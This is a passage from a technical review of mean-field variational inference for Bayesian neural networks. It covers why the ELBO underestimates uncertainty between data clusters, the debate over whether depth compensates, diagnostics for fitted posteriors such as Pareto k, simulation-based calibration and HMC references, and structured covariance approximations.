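Neither construction shows that training would find such a posterior. The expected log-likelihood depends only on predictions at the training inputs. If two mean-field posteriors make the same predictions there, the one with the smaller KL divergence from the prior has the higher ELBO, whether or not it is uncertain between the clusters. In the construction above, nearly all the weights must have narrow posteriors, and each weight with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds at least 4.1 nats to the divergence under a unit-variance prior.

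Foong and colleagues tested what training finds, using two clusters of points in the plane and ReLU networks with 1 to 10 hidden layers of 50 units. They measured the overconfidence ratio

$$\gamma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{GP}}(f(x))}{\mathrm{Var}_q(f(x))}}$$

at 300 points on the line joining the clusters. The numerator comes from exact inference in the network's infinite-width Gaussian process. For one and two hidden layers, this reference agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

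The mean-field fits were often about ten times too confident in the gap between clusters and somewhat underconfident at the clusters. More depth did not help. A narrower prior reduced the overconfidence in the gap but increased the underconfidence at the clusters, especially in deep networks. The linear regression examples showed the same two errors.

Foong and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the objective or a poor starting point was to blame for the missing in-between uncertainty. They first trained a network with two hidden layers to match the reference mean and variance directly, so that it had in-between uncertainty. They then replaced this objective with the ELBO in steps of 10% and trained on the ELBO alone for another 100,000 iterations. The in-between uncertainty disappeared, so training on the ELBO had moved the network away from a good posterior within the family.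 This is strong evidence against the objective, although it does not identify the global optimum.

Learning the prior's scale from a mean-field ELBO could further reduce the uncertainty between clusters, because the prior limits how far the variance can rise there. In a linear regression with 12 features, Ober recovered the true prior standard deviation of 0.155 with a full-covariance Gaussian. The mean-field fit gave 0.092, which cuts the prior variance to about a third of its true value.

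Underestimating the uncertainty between clusters of data can also lead to poor choices about which data to collect. Foong and colleagues started with five labelled points from the naval dataset and repeatedly labelled the point with the highest predictive variance. The table gives the test errors after 50 more points were labelled. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

| Hidden layers | Gaussian process: chosen | Gaussian process: random | Mean-field: chosen | Mean-field: random |
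|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With one hidden layer, the mean-field network assigned the lowest uncertainty to unsampled clusters near the centre of the data, and it kept choosing points on the outside. In deeper networks, choosing points by their variance did less harm relative to random selection, partly because random selection got worse. At four layers, it was no better than random selection.

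### Correlations from products of independent matrices

Farquhar and colleagues argue that depth can take the place of covariances. Without activation functions, a network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, so only the product of the matrices affects predictions. The entries of that product can be correlated even if the individual weights are independent.

Take two $2 \times 2$ matrices $A$ and $B$ whose entries all have mean 1 and variance 0.04. The top row of $M = AB$ is

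$$m_{11} = a_{11}b_{11} + a_{12}b_{21}, \qquad m_{12} = a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}.$$

Both entries contain $a_{11}$ and $a_{12}$, so they tend to rise and fall together. Their covariance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(a_{11})\,\mathbb{E}[b_{11}]\,\mathbb{E}[b_{12}] + \mathrm{Var}(a_{12})\,\mathbb{E}[b_{21}]\,\mathbb{E}[b_{22}] = 0.08.$$

The variance of each entry is $2(0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04^2) = 0.163$, which makes the correlation 0.49. A third matrix of the same kind also correlates entries that share neither a row nor a column.

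| Entries of the product | Correlation, two matrices | Correlation, three matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Same row | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Same column | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Different row and column | 0 | 0.20 |

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a product of three or more matrices can have correlations between every pair of entries, but not that it can produce every possible covariance matrix. These correlations vanish if every weight has mean zero, and in wide networks with odd activations the best mean-field fit moves its means towards zero.

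An extra layer can even reproduce the ridge from the earlier example with two duplicate weights. If the rows of the first matrix are fixed at $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and the two output weights are independent with variances $1/101$ and 1, the product has exactly the covariance of the true posterior, because the first matrix rotates the axes.

The ELBO would still not favour this solution. With unit priors, holding the four entries of the rotation to a standard deviation of 0.01 adds 17 nats to the KL divergence. Even with the best choice of spread, the loss in the ELBO is more than 4 nats. The gain from following the ridge is only 1.6 nats, which is the divergence between the single-layer independent fit and the exact posterior.

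For ReLU networks, Farquhar and colleagues introduce the local product matrix. Near a given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off, so the network is linear there:

1. Draw one set of weights and record which units are on at the chosen input.
2. Replace each activation by multiplication by 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off.
3. Multiply the weight matrices and these factors together, which gives the network's linear map near that input.
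4. Repeat for many draws and compute the covariances between the entries of the resulting matrices.

In networks trained on pictures of clothing, these matrices had many correlated entries. The proof that all pairs of entries can be correlated covers leaky ReLU, which has a small slope where ReLU is flat, because flat units could disconnect parts of the network. The analysis describes the network near one input at a time, so correlations in a local product matrix do not guarantee in-between uncertainty. That requires functions that agree at two distant inputs and differ between them, and different units may be on across that range.

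### Diagonal and richer covariances at different depths

Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether deeper networks have weight posteriors closer to independent Gaussians. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample from the posteriors of networks with about 1,000 weights and 1 to 10 hidden layers on a two-dimensional classification problem. They then fitted a full-covariance Gaussian to one peak of the samples and compared it with the best independent Gaussian. The error from dropping the covariances was large in shallow networks and fell quickly with depth.

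This result is less firm than it looks. Each run kept only 1,000 samples to estimate a covariance matrix that, for 1,000 weights, has about 500,000 separate entries. For ReLU networks, the samples' accuracy also fell from 99% with one hidden layer to 75% with ten, which suggests that the sampler worked poorly in the deepest networks. Even small correlations between weights can greatly affect predictions, as in the linear network with correlations of 0.01.

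Their other comparisons measure predictions. On the Iris flower dataset, a full-covariance Gaussian beat the mean-field one with a single hidden layer, but the two matched in deeper networks. These networks had only four units per layer, and the results average the best 10 of 100 training runs. For CIFAR-100 image classifiers of depth 2 to 38, Farquhar and colleagues used SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during late training. Diagonal and low-rank covariances gave about the same log-likelihood at every depth. They also collected published results for ImageNet:

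| Network and method | Covariance | Accuracy (%) | Negative log-likelihood | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, VOGN | Diagonal | 67.4 | 1.37 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-18, Noisy K-FAC | Structured | 66.4 | 1.44 | 0.080 |
| DenseNet-161, SWAG | Diagonal | 78.6 | 0.86 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161, SWAG | Low-rank | 78.6 | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152, SWAG | Diagonal | 80.0 | 0.86 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-152, SWAG | Low-rank | 79.1 | 0.82 | 0.028 |

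VOGN and Noisy K-FAC are both variational methods, but they differ in more than their covariance, so the SWAG rows are a cleaner comparison. In those rows, the low-rank covariance halves the calibration error but has no consistent effect on accuracy. The difference in calibration would matter to anyone who relies on the predicted probabilities, though Farquhar and colleagues call it marginal. All these test images resemble the training data, so the results are weak evidence about uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data.

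### Separating the family, the objective and the optimiser

The theorems in the two papers are compatible, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. The disagreement is about how much the existence of a good posterior should reassure someone who trains with the ELBO.

| Question | Most direct evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the family represent in-between uncertainty? | The variance limit and the two-layer constructions | Not with one hidden ReLU layer on the covered segments; yes with two |
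| Does the ELBO favour it? | Training that starts from a good posterior | Not in the small regression problem tested |
| Does ordinary training find it? | Overconfidence ratios at 1 to 10 layers | Much too little of it at every depth tested |
| Do covariances improve predictions on familiar data? | SWAG on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet | Little for accuracy, more for calibration |

Farquhar and colleagues trained mean-field networks on 1,500 points in two intervals. Uncertainty barely rose between the intervals with one hidden layer but rose clearly with three, though less than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. However, they used a temperature of 65, chosen after trying values from 0.1 to 100. If this temperature multiplies the KL term, it reduces the data's influence as much as cutting the 1,500 observations to about 23. This single run shows that a deep mean-field network can have in-between uncertainty,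 but not that the ordinary ELBO produces it. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) presents the same comparison and still describes it as a demonstration of what is possible.

A deeper network is also a different model. A mean-field approximation in a deep network can match the posterior of a shallow network with full covariances without matching the deep network's own posterior, which has its own correlations. Foong and colleagues compare each network with exact inference at the same depth, so their experiments test the approximation better. A deeper mean-field network may still be a sensible choice for someone who only needs good predictions.

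### Later results on depth

Later results conflict on whether depth improves mean-field fits. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared networks with 1 to 6 layers of 20 units. For mean-field ReLU networks, the prediction error and the share of observations inside the predicted intervals improved with depth, and the deeper networks outperformed Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. As layers were added, the sampler's results with ReLU got worse and it became less practical to run, so the comparison may partly reflect poor sampling. With a second activation function, the mean-field fit also tended to improve with depth, but it predicted much worse at five layers.

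*Variational Bayesian Bow tie Neural Networks with Shrinkage* (2024) found the opposite tendency on a simple nonlinear problem, where performance generally deteriorated with depth. Its method, which uses a prior that shrinks unneeded weights, was more robust to depth than mean-field variational inference and Bayes by Backprop. Both papers measure average performance, which can improve even if the variance in the gaps between clusters stays too low.

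Two other methods change the approximation instead of adding depth. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each weight matrix as a product $AB^\top$ of two thin matrices and fits distributions over their entries, so weights that share a factor become correlated. With independent Gaussian factors of rank 10, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would need 40,000 means and variances instead of 2 million. However, its weight matrix could never exceed rank 10. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) fits a distribution over functions instead of weights. On the two-cluster problem of Foong and colleagues, this method's uncertainty rose in the gap between the clusters.

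## Testing a fitted posterior

Low predictive variance between two clusters can come from the data, the prior or the approximation, and it is rarely possible to tell which from a single score. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most compute.

| Check | Extra computation | Detects | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the prior | Forward passes, one fit per extra width | Reversion to the prior | Errors in a fit that does follow the data |
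| Variance by group of inputs | Forward passes, refits for gaps | Excess near the data, shortage elsewhere | Errors in how predictions vary together |
| Joint prediction | Forward passes | Missing or false correlations between inputs | Pairs of inputs unlike those tested |
| Learned weight variances | One control run | Variances that the data never changed | Missing covariances |
| Steps in and out of the Fisher kernel space | Gradients at training inputs | Wrong width by direction | Curved valleys, other peaks |
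| Pareto $k$ | One pass through the data per sample | Directions in which the fit is too narrow | Excess width, unseen peaks |
| Simulation-based calibration | Hundreds of refits | Average miscalibration | Faults specific to the real dataset |
| Reference posterior | Up to millions of passes | Any difference in predictions | Errors in the reference itself |

### Distance from the prior

This check is the width sweep described earlier, with about 1,000 networks drawn from the fit and 1,000 from the prior at each width. Coker and colleagues fitted from ten random starts per width and recorded the largest distance between the fit's mean prediction and the prior's over a grid of inputs. They plotted the same distance for the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network, which shows how far from the prior a correct fit should be.

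The test should compare the fitted posterior's predictions with the prior's at the training inputs, because far from the data even the exact posterior should resemble the prior. It should compare both the mean and the variance, because either can revert to the prior before the other does. A fit that passes may still have the wrong variance at other inputs.

### Variance in four groups of inputs

A test should report predictive variance separately for training inputs, nearby held-out inputs, inputs in gaps between training data, and distant inputs. Pooling these groups can hide errors of opposite sign, like those along the sum and the difference of two duplicate weights.

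In linear regression or a Gaussian process with prior variance $v$ at an input, one observation there with noise variance $\sigma^2$ lowers the variance to $v\sigma^2/(v+\sigma^2)$, which is below $\sigma^2$, and further observations can only lower it more. A predictive variance (excluding noise) above $\sigma^2$ at a training input is therefore too large. For a finite nonlinear network, exceeding this limit suggests a problem but doesn't prove one. The test can also miss large errors. In the earlier linear network with noise variance 0.1, the fit with 10,000 units had a variance of 0.841 at $x=1$ and fails, but the fit with 100 units had 0.074 and passes, although the exact value is about 0.001.

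To test the posterior in gaps and at distant inputs, one can withhold the middle or the end of a feature's range, refit, and divide each squared error on the withheld points by the noise variance $\sigma^2$ plus the predictive variance. The average should be near 1, and a larger value means the fitted posterior is too narrow or the model is wrong. Close to the data, the noise dominates, so the average barely depends on the predictive variance. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.1, doubling a predictive variance of 0.001 lowers the average only from 1 to 0.99. In a gap, the errors at neighbouring inputs tend to share a sign, so 100 withheld points may amount to little more than one independent test.

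### Predicting several inputs together

Suppose two posteriors give the same mean demand at two cold temperatures, with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts at each. The predictions at the two temperatures have a correlation of 0.9 under one posterior and 0 under the other.

| Standard deviation (megawatts) | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand at either temperature | 100 | 100 |
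| Sum of the two demands | 195 | 141 |
| Difference between them | 45 | 141 |
| Second demand, once the first is known | 44 | 100 |

Any score computed one input at a time is the same for both posteriors. If the correct correlation is 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of 50, the posterior with correlation 0 scores 0.37 nats lower per pair on joint log-likelihood.

Predictions at different inputs remain dependent under an independent posterior because they share the same weights, but their correlations can be badly wrong. For the quadratic fitted to points at $-1$ and $1$, the exact correlation between the predictions at 0 and 3 is $-0.99$, but the independent fit gives $+0.10$. Correcting the fit's variance at each input would not fix this error.

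To score a batch of $\tau$ labelled inputs jointly, multiply the likelihoods within each sampled network before averaging over the samples:

$$\log \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p(y_t \mid x_t, w_s).$$

Averaging first and then multiplying gives the usual marginal score. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compared this score with the joint score on random two-dimensional classification problems generated by a small ReLU network. The losses below are KL divergences from the true label probabilities.

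| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Loss, one input | Loss, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Bayes by Backprop does no better than a single network on either the marginal or the joint loss, while the sampler's advantage is far larger on the joint loss, which scores ten inputs together. Tuning does not explain the difference, because the tuning score included the joint loss. In a sequential decision task, performance correlated strongly with the joint loss but not significantly with the marginal loss.

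Ten random inputs are enough in two dimensions but too few in high dimensions. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, point out that random high-dimensional inputs are nearly unrelated, so the joint score adds almost nothing to the marginal one. In logistic regression with five or more input dimensions, even batches of 10,000 did not separate the correct model from a constant 50% forecast by a factor of two. Their remedy, dyadic sampling, picks two random inputs and draws all ten test points from that pair, with a fresh label each time. The repeats reward a model that learns from earlier labels, and the second input penalises a model that treats all inputs as correlated. Real data with one label per input would need close neighbours or slightly altered copies in place of the repeats.

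Wang, Sun and Grosse's *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (2020) estimates the correlations between a regression model's predictions from sampled functions. On synthetic data, they correlate these estimates with the exact values from a known Gaussian process. They found that the joint likelihood alone depends too much on the marginal variances, so on real data they first transform every model's marginal predictions to match a common reference.

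### Learned weight variances

One can save the initial standard deviations, train, and plot the final ones by layer against both the initial values and the prior's. A second run repeats this with the likelihood gradient switched off for the standard deviations. If the final standard deviations from the two runs match, the data had no influence on the spread.

Standard deviations close to the prior's don't by themselves show that a fitted posterior is wrong. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, a near-exact sampler gave most weights of an image classifier and a text classifier almost the same standard deviation as the prior. But an independent Gaussian could match all of these standard deviations and still predict badly, as it does when it matches the variances of two duplicate weights.

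Single-weight distributions carry even less information when the units in a layer are interchangeable, because corresponding weights then have the same distribution in every unit. Histograms of single weights can match even when the two posteriors differ in which weights occur together.

### Steps inside and outside the Fisher kernel space

The linearised posterior predicts how wide a fit should be inside and outside the Fisher kernel space (the weight directions that leave the training predictions unchanged to first order). This leads to the following test:

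1. At the fitted means $\mu$, compute the matrix $J$ of derivatives of the training predictions with respect to the weights.
2. Draw $w$ from the fit and split the step $\delta = w - \mu$ into $\delta_{\text{out}} = J^{+}J\delta$, where $J^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, and $\delta_{\text{in}} = \delta - \delta_{\text{out}}$.
3. Average $\|\delta_{\text{in}}\|^2$ over draws and divide by the dimension of the kernel. Do the same for $\|\delta_{\text{out}}\|^2$ with the rank of $J$.
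4. Run the network at $\mu + t\,\delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu + t\,\delta_{\text{out}}$ for several values of $t$, and record how much the predictions change in each group of inputs.

In the linearised posterior, the variance inside the kernel equals the prior variance $\tau^2$. Outside it, the variance along a direction with singular value $a$ is $1/(a^2/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2)$. Both variances need checking. With two duplicate weights, the independent fit's variance inside the kernel is 0.02, but it should be 1. With 1,024 weights, the variance inside the kernel is 0.91, which is close to correct, but the fit is 92 times too wide outside the kernel.

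Varying the step size shows whether the linear approximation holds. For a ReLU unit with incoming and output weights of 1, a kernel step of length 0.1 changes the slope by 0.005, while a perpendicular step of the same length changes it by 0.146. Halving the step length reduces the first change to a quarter and the second to about half. If full-sized kernel steps disturb the training predictions, the valley is curved and even a full-covariance Gaussian will fit it poorly.

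Some of the width inside the kernel changes no prediction anywhere, as with Rügamer's split units, so step 4 should also include kernel steps drawn from the prior. If the fit's kernel steps move predictions in the gaps much less than the prior's do, the fit is missing uncertainty that affects those predictions.

For the electricity network, this calculation requires only a $100 \times 100$ matrix, $JJ^\top$. For a large network, one can use a sample of the training inputs, but weight changes that preserve the predictions on that sample may change the predictions on the other training inputs.

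### Importance ratios and the Pareto k

A sampled weight vector can be reweighted by the ratio of the true posterior to the fit. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, use the largest of these ratios as a test:

1. Draw $S$ weight vectors and compute $r_s = p(\mathcal{D}\mid w_s)\,p(w_s)/q(w_s)$, using the whole dataset.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest $\min(S/5,\, 3\sqrt S)$ ratios.
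3. Report its shape $\hat k$. Below 0.5 the fit is close, from 0.5 to 0.7 it is usable, and above 0.7 it is unreliable.

The unknown evidence scales every ratio by the same constant, so it does not affect $\hat k$. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), the source of the method, also replaces the largest ratios with their expected values under the fitted Pareto distribution, which makes the reweighted averages more stable.

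For an independent fit to a Gaussian posterior, $k$ has a simple limit as the number of samples grows. The ratio $p/q$ has a finite moment of order $\alpha$ only if $\alpha\Lambda + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{diag}(\Lambda)$ is positive definite, and it follows that

$$k = 1 - \min_{u}\, \frac{\text{fitted variance of } u^\top w}{\text{true variance of } u^\top w}.$$

The threshold of 0.7 therefore requires the fitted posterior to give every combination of weights at least 30% of its true variance. With two duplicate weights, $k = 1 - 1/51 = 0.98$, which clearly fails. With 1,024 weights, $k$ is 0.09, which passes even though the predictive variance along the data is 92 times too large. Estimates from finite samples can be higher, but the limiting value of $k$ depends on where the posterior is too narrow, not where it is too wide.

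The diagnostic detects poor optimisation. In a regression with 100 weights, Yao and colleagues obtained $\hat k = 0.61$ with a strict stopping rule and 4.4 with a loose one. It can also detect a poor approximation when prediction scores don't. In their logistic regressions, strongly correlated inputs made the independent approximation less accurate but prediction easier, so the held-out log-likelihood improved.

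A high $\hat k$ is hard to interpret for neural networks. It depends on every direction in weight space, including those with no effect on predictions, so two units that are identical at all inputs give 0.98 even if only their sum matters. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024) reports that $\hat k$ did not help to judge point estimates of distance. A low value can also mislead. If a fit exactly matches one of two well-separated peaks, the ratio is constant across the fit's samples and $k$ is 0. Computing $\hat k$ for single weights does not solve these problems, because Yao and colleagues found small values for weights whose fitted variances were too large.

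### Refitting simulated datasets

Simulation-based calibration tests the whole fitting procedure on simulated datasets whose true weights are known. The tester draws weights from the prior, simulates a dataset from them, fits the posterior, and records the fraction of posterior samples that fall below the true value of some quantity. After many repetitions, these fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A U-shaped histogram means the fits are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a lopsided histogram means they are biased.

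For a network, the quantity tested should be a prediction at a chosen input, because a weight that can swap places with another or change sign has no stable true value. In the two-weight example, the fit's 90% intervals would contain the truth 98% of the time for the sum and 18% of the time for the difference. Plotting a separate histogram for each group of inputs avoids pooling such opposite errors.

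Yao and colleagues used 1,000 simulated datasets, which is practical only for small networks. Averaging over the prior also hides faults. In a cancer classifier with 7,129 candidate genes, the fit to the real data missed a peak of the posterior and strongly underestimated one coefficient. That coefficient still passed their test for bias because its prior was symmetric about zero. *Posterior SBC* (2025) checks calibration conditional on the observed data. It gives one example in which the ordinary version misses a problem even after many repetitions, and another in which the ordinary version flags a problem for data that are plausible under the prior.

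### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the sampler behind several of the earlier comparisons, treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides over a surface whose height is the negative log posterior:

1. Give the particle a random momentum $m$, drawn from a standard Gaussian.
2. Take many small steps. Each one updates the momentum by half a step along the gradient of the log posterior, moves the weights by a full step along the momentum, and updates the momentum by another half step.
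3. Let $H$ be the height plus $\frac12\|m\|^2$. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1,\, e^{H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}}})$, and otherwise keep the old ones.

Exact motion would conserve $H$, so any change in $H$ comes from moving in finite steps, and step 3 corrects this error. A long enough run then samples the exact posterior, provided every gradient uses the whole dataset.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* applied HMC to a ResNet-20 on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. The distance travelled per sample was $\pi/2$ times the prior's standard deviation, which would be enough to reach an independent point if the distribution being sampled were a Gaussian of that width. With a prior variance of $1/5$ and a step size of $10^{-5}$, each sample takes 70,248 steps, and each step requires a full pass through the data. Three chains of 290 samples each required over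 60 million passes on 512 of Google's AI chips, compared with 500 passes to train one network normally.

The study then compared the predictions of methods that need less computation with those of HMC. Agreement is the share of test images on which two methods choose the same class. Total variation, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the average distance between their class probabilities.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Total variation |
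|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 |
| Single network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 |

HMC chains agree with each other on 94% of images, so 94% is a more realistic upper limit for agreement with HMC than 100%. The mean-field fit is further from the HMC reference than every other method except a single network. This result may partly reflect the optimiser, because the fit started from a pretrained solution and used Adam. The study did not test IVON.

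### Whether the reference has converged

A convergence statistic $\hat R$ near 1 suggests that the chains sample the same distribution. In the same study, $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews. $\hat R$ was also low for most weights, but very large for some.

Under degeneracy, $\hat R$ computed on the weights can be high even when the chains' predictions agree, for example when the chains are in different orderings of the units. It can also be low when the predictions disagree. In the linear network with 100 pairs of weights, if one chain is stuck at slope 1 and another at slope $-1$, every weight has mean zero and nearly the same variance in both chains, so $\hat R$ is close to 1 for every weight even though the predictions are opposite. Computing $\hat R$ on predictions, including those in gaps, avoids both errors.

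Laurent and colleagues found direct evidence that the published HMC chains do not explore all of weight space. Because hidden units are interchangeable, the largest weight in a layer should be equally likely to belong to any unit. Among 750 HMC samples, it belonged to a few units far too often, with a p-value around $10^{-300}$. The same test on the first layer of 750 separately trained networks gave a p-value of 0.94. The test greatly exaggerates the significance of the HMC result because it treats successive samples as independent. Even so, the chains clearly stayed close to a few orderings of the units.

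Missing permuted copies does not harm the chains' predictions. It would be more serious if all three chains missed the same functionally different region, which comparing the chains cannot rule out. The study is therefore strong evidence that the mean-field fit differs from a much better approximation, but weaker evidence about the exact size of the difference.

### Smaller references with exact predictions

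A reduced problem can avoid the question of convergence. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, allow the inner weights only $J$ fixed settings $U_1, \ldots, U_J$ and keep a Gaussian prior on the output weights. Each setting leaves a Bayesian linear regression with an exact answer, so the prediction is an exact mixture:

$$p(y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D}) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(y_*;\, m_j, v_j), \qquad \pi_j \propto p(\mathcal{D}\mid U_j) \text{ for equally likely settings.}$$

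The same construction gives joint predictions at several inputs. With 200,000 settings drawn from a Gaussian prior, some predictive distributions had several peaks, which a mean and a variance cannot describe. Fisher and Marzouk also built settings that all fit the training data equally well. When they restricted the prior to those settings, the predictive variance did not shrink as the numbers of inputs, hidden units and observations grew together. Wide predictions from a large network are therefore not always caused by errors in the approximation.

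The mixture is the exact posterior under the discrete prior, but it may be far from the posterior under the continuous prior. With 100 or more inputs and about as many hidden units as observations, a single setting often took nearly all the probability. This can happen because 200,000 draws cover a space of thousands of weights very thinly. A low effective number of settings, $1/\sum_j \pi_j^2$, is a warning of this. A network with one input and three hidden units has only six inner weights, so a few hundred thousand draws can cover them well on a small dataset. The mixture is then a nearly exact reference for testing an independent Gaussian fitted under the continuous prior.

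### Comparing weight samples

Laurent and colleagues compare posteriors in weight space after removing the known symmetries. They rescale each ReLU unit's incoming weights to length 1, compensate in the next layer, and sort the units into a fixed order. Without these steps, two weight samples that compute the same function look far apart if their units are in different orders. The researchers then compare two sets of samples by averaging functions from a chosen smooth class over each set. The largest difference between the two averages for any one function is the maximum mean discrepancy.

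On CIFAR-10, the distance from a mean-field fit to the HMC samples was 0.067 before removing permutations and 0.066 after, so permutations account for little of the distance. Combining ten mean-field fits reduced it to about 0.027. But the measure is computed separately for each layer, so it doesn't capture correlations between layers.

Their main comparisons use 1,000 separately trained networks as the target, because HMC required too much computation. Training finds peaks but doesn't capture the width around them, so this target favours ensembles by construction. Their variational fits also used an unusually small coefficient on the KL term, $2 \times 10^{-9}$ on CIFAR. If the loss averages over 50,000 images, the coefficient for the full KL term would be $2 \times 10^{-5}$, so these fits correspond to a temperature of about $10^{-4}$ and provide little evidence about mean-field posteriors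 at $T=1$.

### Accuracy, calibration and detection scores

Accuracy depends mostly on the predictive mean, and a fit can be more accurate than the posterior it approximates. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images in the HMC study, the mean-field fit was 75.4% accurate and HMC was 70.9% accurate, but the two predicted the same class for only 75.5% of images.

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy on average, and many mixtures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty give the same confidence. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. A 50% forecast of heads on the first toss is calibrated for both, but only the second coin involves epistemic uncertainty, which one toss removes. In the HMC study, the mean-field fit and the ensemble were the best calibrated methods on CIFAR-10. HMC itself was underconfident, so a closer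 match to the posterior would have worsened their calibration.

Out-of-distribution detection tests only how inputs are ranked, so multiplying every predictive variance by 100 doesn't change how well a variance-based detector scores. Methods that represent no posterior can also do very well. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, HMC ranked a photograph of a house number as more uncertain than a CIFAR-10 image 88% of the time, while a specialised detector based on distances between hidden features ranked the pair correctly 99% of the time. The result also depends on which out-of-distribution images the tester chooses. House numbers are easy to tell from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so detecting them is little evidence about the variance in a gap between two clusters of training data.

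## Choosing a Gaussian that follows the degenerate directions

If a Gaussian fit has the wrong widths because it treats the weights as independent, the direct remedy is to let them vary together. A full covariance matrix gives every pair of weights its own covariance, but few networks are small enough for one. Approximations that need less memory keep only some covariances, and the choice of which to keep matters more than the number of values stored.

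### Structured covariances for one layer

Take a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and therefore a million weights. The counts below include the means.

| Posterior over the layer | Numbers stored | Weights that can be correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | $5 \times 10^{11}$ | All pairs, freely |
| Diagonal plus rank 10 | 12,000,000 | All pairs, through 10 shared directions |
| Kronecker product | 2,001,000 | All pairs, through one input matrix and one output matrix |
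| Independent Gaussians | 2,000,000 | None |
| One weight matrix times random row and column factors | 1,004,000 | Pairs in the same row or column |
| Tridiagonal, one shared correlation | 1,000,002 | Neighbours in the list of weights |

At four bytes per number, the full covariance takes 2 terabytes for this layer alone. For the electricity network it takes a few dozen kilobytes, so the full covariance is the obvious choice for networks of up to a few thousand weights.

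A Kronecker covariance sets $\mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij}, W_{i'j'}) = U_{ii'}V_{jj'}$, where $U$ describes how weights vary together across outputs and $V$ describes how they vary together across inputs. It has this form because the gradient for one example is an outer product of a vector over the outputs and a vector over the inputs. For a single linear layer with equal noise on every output, the exact posterior has this form, so a Kronecker fit removes all the error from duplicate inputs while storing about as many numbers as independent Gaussians. But it doesn't link different layers. A ReLU unit with incoming and output weights of 1, observed 50 times at $x=1$, has the same linearised precision matrix as the two duplicate weights, so a fit that treats layers as independent is again twice too wide in the direction that the data determine.

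A diagonal plus low-rank covariance adds a few wide directions to an independent fit. That suits two duplicate weights, which have one wide direction, but a heavily degenerate posterior has the opposite shape, narrow in a few directions and wide in all the others. With 1,024 duplicate weights, every pair has a small negative covariance, and matching them all requires rank 1,023. Suppose we add ten directions at right angles to the data direction and give each its correct variance of 1. The best variance for the remaining directions is then 0.910 instead of 0.911, while the correct value along the data is 0.0099. Low-rank covariances did halve the calibration error of SWAG in the ImageNet comparison, so real networks may be kinder to them than this example. (For such methods, *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* gives a formula that comes to 1,020,000 numbers here, but the factor it describes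 has ten entries per weight, or 10 million on its own.)

Random row and column factors can produce correlations of the wrong sign. Suppose two duplicate units feed one output through weights with mean 1, and one random factor with standard deviation 0.1 multiplies every weight into that output. The sum of the two weights then has variance 0.04 and their difference has variance 0, whereas independent weights with the same spread would give 0.02 for both. The true posterior is instead narrow in the sum and wide in the difference.

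Posch and Pilz (2019) proposed the tridiagonal version in *Correlated Parameters to Accurately Measure Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*. Each weight's standard deviation is proportional to its mean, and every pair of neighbouring weights in a layer has the same correlation. In a large layer, that correlation must stay between about $-0.5$ and $0.5$, so it cannot reach the $-0.98$ that two duplicate units require. Which weights are neighbours also depends on the order in which the software stores them.

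For a linearised network with Gaussian noise, the posterior precision is $J^\top J/\sigma^2 + I/\tau^2$, which is the prior precision plus a term in which each scalar observation narrows at most one direction. The precision, not the covariance, therefore has a simple low-rank form. Storing $J$ takes $N \times P$ numbers, but backpropagation can compute products with $J$ as needed. The next three methods rely on this.

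### Measuring distance by predictions

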